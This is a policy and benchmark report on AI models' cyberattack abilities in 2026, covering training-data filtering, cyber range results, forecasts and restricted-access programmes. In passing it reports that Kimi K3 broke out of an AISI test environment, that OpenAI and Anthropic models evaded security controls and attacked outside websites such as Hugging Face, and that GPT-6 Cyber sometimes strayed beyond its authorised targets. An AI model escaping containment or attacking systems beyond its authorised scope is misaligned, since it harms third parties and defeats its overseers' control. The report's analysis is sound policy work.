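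K3 may have kept so much skill for several reasons. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3 kept whatever it had learned in pretraining. The filter may also have missed some security material, which is hard to separate from ordinary code. And the improvement may have come from better programming ability. Colville reports that Moonshot credited the better quality of its coding data.

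Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations. A developer would learn more by filtering the training data from the start of pretraining, but the comparison would then require two pretraining runs, which would cost far more.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the filtering reduced coding skill. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures, which come from Moonshot, suggest that the loss was not severe. A coding score for the unfiltered version would be much stronger evidence.

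The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* noted that nobody had independently verified the results when Moonshot announced the model. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, so anyone with enough hardware can now test the released version. Checking the claim about filtering also requires the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private.

### How close did it come to Mythos 5?

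Colville reports that Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic introduced in June, beats K3.1 Pro by only 3 percentage points on "a key cybersecurity benchmark", which he doesn't name. It is probably not Moonshot's own test, because if that test has 21 tasks, scores on it can differ only in steps of about 4.8 points.

Moonshot's table omits Mythos 5 but includes two public exploit benchmarks. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, against 83.0 for Fable 5.1 and 100 for Astra. On ExploitGym it scored 20.7, less than half of Astra's 42.4. If Mythos 5 were 3 points ahead of K3.1 Pro, it would score about 78 on ExploitBench or 24 on ExploitGym, below Fable 5.1 in either case.

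So K3.1 Pro may well have come close to a model from June, but it was not close to the best models of October. The gap to the American models may be even wider than these scores show, because the table lists them "with fallback", so an older model may have answered some of the security questions in place of the newer ones. Maier adds that the rivals' scores come from a mix of public leaderboards, company documents and Moonshot's own runs, so the testing conditions may differ.

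Three points could also be noise, or depend on the number of attempts and the token budget. The figure shows at most that a filtered open-weight model can reach a level that Anthropic had recently kept for selected customers.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It doesn't claim that the model is harmless. Moonshot's limit has the same weakness as the contingency clauses, because it rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September and had been out for three months by 3 December, so Moonshot could now publish any model that scores below Astra's 100 on ExploitBench and still meet its own test.

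The test also compares what the models can do without accounting for safeguards. The public version of Astra has them, while a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro has no filters or monitoring from Moonshot. A criminal wants the best model that will do the job. By that standard, K3.1 Pro may be better than any earlier model, since Artificial Analysis gave it the highest cybersecurity scores of any open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test, though, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was slightly ahead, probably by one task.

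### Others that have tried to reduce the skill

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content. The company filtered out exploit development, penetration testing and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Since penetration testing is defensive work, Tencent removed some defensive knowledge as well as offensive knowledge. Without a score for an unfiltered Hy4, outsiders can't tell how much of either it removed.

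Anthropic tried something similar with a closed model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber capabilities, which is not a claim that they worked. By September its public successor, Opus 5.5, was scoring 91.0 on ExploitBench, according to Moonshot's table, so if Anthropic still reduces these capabilities in its Opus models, much of the skill remains.

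Other Chinese developers have chosen different methods. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, Ding and Anderson write in a report that Business Standard carried in November. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Such warnings do not reduce the model's abilities, and they protect only the organisations that repair the flaws in time. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher said at a conference in early November that his company was exploring limits on some capabilities.

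In mid-October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot announced its filtering about a week later, and Tencent followed within two weeks. The proposal's publication is unlikely to have prompted the filtering, because a company has to choose its training data before it trains a model, and neither could have retrained a flagship in a week or two. The companies may have known the proposal was coming, or they may have had their own reasons. One possible reason for Moonshot is its embarrassment after Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

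The same timing makes it unlikely that Tencent copied Moonshot's announcement. The two companies were probably responding to similar pressures. Alibaba was under those pressures too, but its policy differed from theirs.

### Can attackers put the skill back?

Restoring a missing skill takes more work than fine-tuning away a model's refusals, because someone has to supply the security material that the developer removed. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though it is "not perfect".

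The attacker would also need a lot of hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to IT之家. Running the model takes far more than a home computer, and retraining it takes even more. This is out of reach for a teenager, but a government agency could do it, and so could a criminal group with enough money to rent the machines.

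Moonshot's unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what such an attacker would gain. It had the same base model as the released version and scored 90.5%, compared with 81.0%. The attacker might therefore spend a large sum to solve two more tasks out of 21, and many would just use the released model as it is.

This result is rather awkward for filtering. Attackers have no need to restore the skill if filtering removes only a little of it, and well-funded attackers would have a reason to put it back if filtering removed a lot, although everyone else would be left with a less capable model. Filtering is probably most useful against people who can download or rent a model but can't retrain it.

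### The argument for teaching models to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that this approach is too defensive. They think AI-driven attacks are inevitable, and that defenders need models trained to attack so they can predict what criminals will do and fix the flaws first.

They start with the cost of an attack. An attack is worth trying if its chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost. Suppose a small firm's data is worth $2,000 to a criminal and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Each attempt is then worth $20 on average. A human expert costs much more than that, so skilled criminals have mostly ignored small firms and concentrated on rich targets. An AI agent that costs $5 per attempt would make a profit even though it fails 99 times in 100. Unreliable agents can therefore do a lot of damage, and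 small organisations with neglected software are no longer protected by being unprofitable to attack.

Zhuo and colleagues, who published in February, think filtering fails because the risk comes mainly from general reasoning and programming. An attack on an obscure program can't depend on memorised exploits if none were ever published. An agent can also look up information while it works, so it may still find material that was missing from its training. Moonshot's result eight months later fits their argument quite well.

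They propose better tests that cover whole attacks, and agents that learn by practising in cyber ranges instead of following fixed instructions. They also want attack agents confined to isolated, audited ranges. Developers would use what the agents found to train separate defensive models that could be released safely.

In a preprint dated 4 February, the researchers described agents trained to discover unknown flaws as "underexplored". OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex the next day. By September, Astra was finding and exploiting unreported flaws in Chrome. So at least one developer is already doing much of what the researchers asked for, and the open question is whether it can control the results.

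Zhuo and colleagues answer several objections. One is that criminals will avoid costly, unreliable tools, but they reply that phishing kits were unreliable at first and still made money. Another is that AI progress may stall. They answer that existing models already strain defences and that planning for a stall would be risky. They concede that keeping trained attack agents in responsible hands is a significant challenge, and suggest that this will have to be done through access controls because training a model to refuse can't achieve it.

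Events since February have made that concession look more serious. According to Ding and Anderson, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported over the summer that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test, the kind of setting where Zhuo and colleagues want attack agents to stay. Better isolation may fix this, but a plan that depends on containment needs stronger evidence that developers can achieve it.

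A defensive model without attack skills would also be weaker, because it couldn't confirm a flaw by exploiting it. The researchers would leave exploitation to the contained agents and pass the results on, which might work for widely used software. This would probably help less for a company with private code that no outside agent has tested.

The argument also doesn't apply equally to every developer. OpenAI can train an attack model and give it only to vetted defenders. If Moonshot trained one and published the weights, attackers would get it too. Zhuo and colleagues want developers to release attack skills in stages and keep the strongest agents contained, so they don't recommend publishing such a model's weights. An open-weight developer could accept most of their argument and still filter its training data, if it thought some defenders would get a trained attack model from someone else.

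## How well policies and incentives predict which model can attack

In early 2026, Anthropic would have been an odd guess for the developer that would build the model most capable of cyberattacks if one looked only at safety policies, because it was the company best known for caution, but a sensible guess if one looked at how each developer made its money. How good either kind of guess is depends on how much the developers' models differ.

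### Epoch AI's cyber index

Developers rarely run the same tests, so Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Epoch AI also adjusts for faulty tasks. For example, it treats 95% as full marks on CyberGym because about one in twenty of the benchmark's task descriptions is too vague.

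Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of that trend each new model was. In June 2026, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). In April, then, Anthropic had a model with a score expected around November, and OpenAI had one with a score expected around July. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain.

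Some of that lead appeared late in the development of Mythos Preview. Testers used two versions of the model, and the early one was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. The two versions therefore differed about as much as the two companies' models did.

The lead didn't last long either. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) updated the index in July, and by then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old trend.

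### Two models released a day apart

CyScenarioBench comes from Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments. Its tasks resemble cyber ranges, and a run counts as a success only if the model completes the whole task. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the figures from different developers are comparable.

| Model | Developer | Released | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
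| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 29.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | By early June 2026 | 16.6% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026, restricted | 36.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro is about five months older than Mythos Preview, and models improved so quickly in those months that Gemini's score of zero is a poor guide to Google's position in April. Muse Spark is a much fairer comparison because Meta released it one day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Meta and Anthropic were clearly far apart on this test.

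Muse Spark may have had some hacking skill despite scoring 0%. All-or-nothing scoring can turn a moderate difference in reliability into a huge difference in results, as with a 20-step exploit.

The table also shows that a model's developer alone predicts little about the model's ability to attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed nearly twice as many runs as Opus 4.8, which the company sold to the general public.

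### Results from the British ranges

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests several developers' models on its own cyber ranges, so its results depend less on what the companies choose to publish. It had reported in April that Mythos Preview could not finish the range with industrial equipment, called Cooling Tower. A newer version finished it a few weeks later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

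| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | Never finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that the model also beat Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Ten attempts per model are too few to tell which is better at The Last Ones. If the two were equally good, a result at least as favourable to Mythos Preview as 6 against 3 would still occur about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower adds some support for Anthropic's lead, because no other model had finished it.

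By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger protections, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had taken over the network in every completed run. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A true success rate as low as 78% could still produce 12 successes in 12 runs, but the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large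 to be due to chance.

The range was still easier to attack than a well-run company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were switched off, the range had automated protection but no security staff, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

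AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any other developer, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI is the only developer at this level or the only one AISI has tested.

### What little is known about Gemini 4 and Grok

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and said it could find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help. Argon's results for finding flaws come from internal tests, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). In a test by Wiz, a security company, Argon attacked live web systems without seeing their source code and did better than Google's 3.8 Flash Cyber. That comparison didn't include models from other developers.

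Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives scores for six models from around the same time on CWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair security flaws. It also gives scores for most of them on the Vals index, which tests general work in finance, law, coding and tax.

| Model | General work (Vals) | Repairing flaws (CWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% | 68% |
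| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 68% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 58.2% | 55% |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.0% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not given | 58% |

Five developers' scores are much closer together on repair than on the tests of attack. That may be because repair is easier or more widely taught, or because Google and Meta caught up between April and October. Fable 5.1's low score may reflect its safeguards, since Anthropic configured it to block some security tasks. A high score for repair also doesn't establish skill at attack, and no published result establishes how good Grok 4.7 is at attacking.

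### Five rules, tested on five cases

People who predict what a developer will build usually rely on some version of these five rules:

- The developer with the best general model also has the best attacker.
- The stricter a developer's written policy, the weaker its attacker.
- The more a developer gains commercially from hacking skill, the stronger its attacker.
- Each developer soon does what a rival has just done.
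- Developers at greater legal risk build less of the skill, or release less of it.

The table tests the rules on five events from 2026. "Strictness" means a framework's overall score in the SaferAI study, which ranked Anthropic first.

| Rule | Anthropic's Mythos Preview leads | GPT-5.5 comes close within weeks | Meta's Muse Spark scores 0% | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Chinese firms cut back in autumn |
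|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Right | Right | Probably right | No prediction | No prediction |
| Strictness of policy | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Business incentive | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong, at least at first |
| Rival's last move | No prediction | Right, by luck | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear |
| Legal exposure | Wrong | Wrong | No prediction | Right | Mostly right |

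General capability predicts well which models can attack, because hacking draws on the same skills as other long programming jobs. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for ordinary software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The similar rates suggest a common cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill also rose with its programming skill, even though Moonshot had filtered out security material.

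The rule is less useful for ranking models that are close in capability. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, written before the general release, judged GPT-5.6 Sol better than GPT-5.5 but "still short of Mythos" overall. A few weeks later, Sol beat Mythos 5 on The Last Ones. The ranking of general capability is also disputed. Argon came top of the Vals index, but Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he isn't tempted to use it over the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

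Business incentive is the best predictor in the table, partly because this report rated each company's incentives using contracts, prices and products from 2026, which already reflect some of the outcome being predicted. The ratings also put OpenAI and Anthropic level, so they could not have been used to predict which would lead in April. The Chinese cutbacks count against the rule unless the proposed export ban raised the expected downside of having the skill. That explanation is reasonable, but it was easier to think of after the fact.

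The two best predictors, general capability and incentives, are hard to separate because the companies with the strongest general models are mostly the ones that sell coding tools. Grok 4.7 is a rare case where the two give different predictions. It came last of five on general work but tied for first at repairing flaws, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that sells coding tools and has few reservations about cyber skill. However, one score on a test of defence is weak evidence that incentives predict better than general capability.

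The rule about rivals is right about GPT-5.5 only by accident. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it must have done most of the training beforehand. Meta released a model a day after Anthropic's announcement, but that model was far less capable than Mythos Preview. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, when the leading American developers were restricting their best models. Rivals' conduct is more useful for predicting the terms of release. Anthropic, OpenAI and then Google each gave a strong cyber model to vetted defenders before the public, whether or not they were copying one another.

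### Does legal risk hold developers back?

The Chinese cutbacks are the best evidence that policies and incentives predict which models can attack. They followed draft restrictions on exports of 40 technologies, including AI, which China's commerce ministry published on 16 October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

The companies had chosen their training data by then, but they may have expected the draft. In July, Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. Because that report came three months before the draft, it is better evidence for the rule than any explanation offered since.

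The draft could also limit the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading", according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. That would give a company that wants foreign customers a reason to stay slightly behind the leader. Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing the cyber frontier with open weights may be a sincere safety policy, but under such a law it would also help the company keep its foreign customers.

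American legal risk has had no comparable effect on what companies build. OpenAI and Anthropic are well within reach of American courts and regulators, and they built the spring's two strongest models for cyberattacks. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* suggests that Google limited Argon's release partly to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. The comparison is weak because Anthropic's dispute was over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, before it had announced Mythos Preview. Even if fear of the government shaped Argon's release, it didn't stop Google from training the model for security work.

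DeepSeek fits the rule poorly because it faced the same draft as Moonshot and Tencent but was still only exploring limits in early November. The draft was still a proposal in mid-November, so its effect on developers is not yet known.

### Why the cautious company had the strongest attacker

Anthropic's lead in April is consistent with its having a safety policy. Most such policies apply only once a model is already dangerous, and Anthropic's probably had no threshold for cyber capabilities.

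One of the two leading developers contradicts the rule whether we compare whole policies or only their cyber sections. If we compare only the cyber sections, Anthropic is the lax company, and its model's strength at attacking fits the rule. But OpenAI, which had the most detailed cyber thresholds of the five American developers, is then the strict one, and its models came second in April and first by December.

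Caution may even lead a company to build frontier models. A company that fears losing its influence if it stops alone has to keep building models as capable as its rivals', and such models can hack. Anthropic's caution instead changed how it released Mythos Preview. Only about 40 organisations had the model by the end of April, according to Axios.

A careful developer is also more likely to test its models for hacking skill and announce the results. Anthropic's lead was real, since AISI independently confirmed much of it. But a developer that tests less could have a model that is good at hacking without anyone noticing, which would make the public ranking wrong even if every developer reported honestly.

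### First, deliberate or widely available

"Which developer is the biggest cyber risk?" combines three forecasts, and they have different answers.

A developer's written policy adds almost nothing to a forecast of who will reach a capability first. Forecasting this requires recent results from hard tests run on several developers' models, ideally including unreleased versions. On such tests, Anthropic led in April and OpenAI in July. OpenAI's models are also the only ones known to have solved Zero Energy.

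Predicting which developers will deliberately train models for hacking requires knowing what went into the training. OpenAI has acknowledged such training for GPT-5.3-Codex. Hindustan Times reported that Google said it had trained Argon to be "highly capable at cybersecurity defense". Anthropic denied having explicitly trained Mythos Preview for its hacking skills. If that is true, Anthropic led in hacking capability in April without setting out to, and a regulator watching only for deliberate training would have missed it.

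Predicting who will make offensive cyber skill widely available requires evidence about export law, business models and whether developers release their weights. The developer need not have one of the most capable models. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson, although DeepSeek has not led any of the attack tests described here. For many criminals, a model that they can run and adjust themselves is evidently good enough.

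The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee concluded in a joint report in November that open-weight distribution is a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. If so, Chinese companies will keep publishing strong models. But the Chinese government has sent mixed signals. About three weeks after the draft export rules appeared, Premier Li Qiang praised open-source AI at a state-backed conference as a way to share AI's benefits internationally, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. That autumn, Alibaba withheld its weights while Moonshot published its own, so a forecast that treated Chinese developers as one actor would have been wrong about one of them.

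### How much five cases can show

Business incentive's four out of five is not impressive by itself, because it is easy to find a rule that fits five events. If each of the five rules had only an even chance of being right about each event, the chance that at least one rule got four or more right would still be about 65%. The events also aren't independent, since several involve the same few companies and the same jump in capability.

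Many of the scores also come from the developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google each published their own models' results on CyScenarioBench, which Irregular designed. Public tests are also becoming too easy. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that testers are "very far away" from measuring what a model could do in a real environment. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* adds that American agencies were preparing a classified system of benchmarks. Those benchmarks may give officials better evidence, but outsiders won't be able to check forecasts against them.

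Predictions made in advance are more informative than rules fitted afterwards, and those about capability underestimated how fast models would improve. Anthropic expected that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber skills comparable to Mythos Preview's, but GPT-5.5 nearly matched it within weeks. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra then did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both organisations were well informed and had access to the models, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate its rivals' abilities. Anyone using their next estimates should probably shorten them.

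### A forecast for early 2027

In the first half of 2027, OpenAI or Anthropic will probably have the model that scores highest on any hard test of cyberattack skill that an independent body gives to several developers' models. A probability of about 85% seems reasonable, with most of the rest going to Google. Present results favor OpenAI over Anthropic. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, doesn't change these estimates much, because a company can keep training and testing models it isn't selling to the public.

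Whichever company leads, the other will more likely than not come close within six months. Google, Meta and xAI will probably also pass the level Mythos Preview reached in April, if they haven't already, as a result of making their models better at programming. Their written policies give little reason to expect otherwise.

The first open-weight model to match GPT-6 Astra will probably be Chinese. Moonshot and DeepSeek are the best candidates, judging by their recent exploit scores. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach that level during 2027. The timing is the least certain part of the forecast. If Beijing adopts the export rules roughly as drafted, a Chinese company could have such a model for months without publishing its weights.

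## Who gets to use the models that can attack

A developer that wants to restrict access to a strong hacking model it has built must choose who can use it. Anthropic mostly picks organisations whose software many people depend on, while OpenAI lets security workers apply. A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't choose its users.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Axios counted about 40 organisations with access at the end of April, while Anthropic puts the initial group at roughly 50. On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more.

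Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice of new partners. Most provide critical infrastructure such as power, water or communications, and many maintain code that other organisations rely on. For most of them, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* reports that the Financial Times named Samsung, the payment-messaging network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the newcomers.

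The selection makes sense if a few repairs can protect a lot of people. When a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits, including companies that can't use the model. A partner must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, but the announcement doesn't list those requirements or describe what Anthropic monitors afterwards.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. One week later, it launched two Mythos-class models after developing safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026). It released Fable 5, the more heavily guarded of the two, to the public and kept Mythos 5 restricted.

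Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, and it is unlikely to have fully achieved both in a week. Fable 5's safeguards also catch some legitimate security work, so Anthropic seems to have decided that strong but imprecise safeguards were good enough for the public version. In September it updated both models to version 5.1.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

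OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot in February and had three levels by May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a working attack on a published flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write one. For verified defenders, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack but refused to aim it at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure, also accepted the request to aim it at a live website.

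In August OpenAI reorganised access into the two tiers of Daybreak, which organisations and approved individuals can join. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the controls as identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal declarations. Since 1 September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key. This is sensible because someone who stole a member's password could otherwise bypass the vetting.

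OpenAI also measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as those for chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue turns off the filters that screen requests, but doing so makes almost no difference on this test because the model itself still refuses. Blue should help more with everyday work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in, which the filters sometimes block by mistake. A security worker who needs a working exploit has to get access to Red.

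OpenAI has given fewer people access to its newest models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would be able to use GPT-6 Astra's full power. On 5 November, OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6 Cyber, a version made for security research. A select group of Red customers got it first, and the rest were to get it over the following weeks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

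### Checking what the user is up to

Proof of a user's identity, such as a passport, doesn't show whether they have permission to attack a particular server. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorised. For its first specialised model, OpenAI relied mainly on stronger verification, monitoring and limits on approved uses.

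GPT-6 Cyber has more checks while it runs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes monitoring that compares the model's behaviour with what the user is authorised to do, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. By default, API requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved. The model is also supposed to stay within the boundaries a researcher sets, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a main selling point.

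A vetted user with honest intentions can still do damage if the model attacks something other than the intended target. In OpenAI's tests, which left out the safety instructions it normally adds, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs (about one in 1,400), compared with 5.51% (about one in 18) for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This is a large improvement if it holds outside OpenAI's own tests, but a security team running thousands of jobs would still see a few failures.

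### Google's programme, and no programme at all

Google used to emphasise a small, cheap model for scanning large amounts of code repeatedly. Shao reports that Google now also gives vetted defenders its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails, through its Fairwind Program. So by November all three leading American developers offered restricted access to a top model.

Open weights give users more control over a model than any of these programmes do. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can retrain it, but OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the technical page for developers, lists fine-tuning as unsupported, so even a Red customer can't retrain that model.

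| | Glasswing | Daybreak | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organisations Anthropic selects | Organisations and individuals OpenAI approves | Anyone with the hardware |
| Entry checks | Anthropic's security requirements | Identity, account security, legal declarations | None |
| What the user gets | A Mythos model, run by Anthropic or its licensees | General models (Blue) or Cyber models (Red), run by OpenAI or its licensees | The model itself |
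| Monitoring | Not described in the June announcement | By OpenAI, with extra checks for GPT-6 Cyber | None by the developer |
| Can the developer end access? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row covers what the developer can do technically, but neither Anthropic's June announcement nor OpenAI's August one explains what would get a user removed, how quickly, or whether the user could appeal. A government can also restrict access, as when parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits.

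A hospital or bank that builds its defences around one of these models could lose access to it because of a false alarm or a dispute between the developer and a government. Downloaded weights don't carry this risk, which is one legitimate reason for a defender to prefer them.

### The argument for a small circle

In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. It argues that if defenders of the most important software get such a model first, they can find and repair the software's flaws before attackers have the same help.

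A small group is also easier to trust. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing the model or letting someone steal access to it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. Anyone running a large programme has to assume that some bad users will get in, and so must rely much more on monitoring and quick removal than someone running a small one.

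Anthropic wants to widen access beyond a small group. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and it plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. It defends widening access in stages, starting with the most important software.

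### The argument for wide access

OpenAI holds that no company should decide centrally who may defend themselves. It expects attackers to get these skills anyway, so it thinks the safest course is to equip as many trustworthy defenders as possible first. A developer can't know which small company will be attacked next, and an intruder may get in through software that seems unimportant.

OpenAI still decides who gets access: it approves each member of Daybreak and chose who would get GPT-6 Cyber first. It disagrees with Anthropic over how many people to admit and on what grounds. Anthropic considers how much damage an attack on the applicant's software would do, while OpenAI mainly checks that applicants are who they claim to be and are doing authorised work. A freelance researcher could therefore qualify with OpenAI but would have little chance with Anthropic.

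Wide access is also good business for OpenAI. Shao cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity will nearly double this year, to $51.3 billion. OpenAI would therefore have reason to favour wide access even if the security case were weaker, though a commercial motive doesn't make its argument wrong.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Glasswing's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, alone found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. These figures show that the model finds flaws, but Anthropic's argument also depends on someone fixing them.

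Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been checking Anthropic's public records, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his counts up to the start of November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
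| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the valid entries had been fixed after seven months. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger and marked 15 as fixed. At that rate, maintainers would need more than 50 years to clear the backlog. More entries have probably been fixed than the ledger shows, because it may be slow to record repairs and may miss those that partners make to their own private code. But the gap between findings and fixes is too big for these recording problems to explain all of it.

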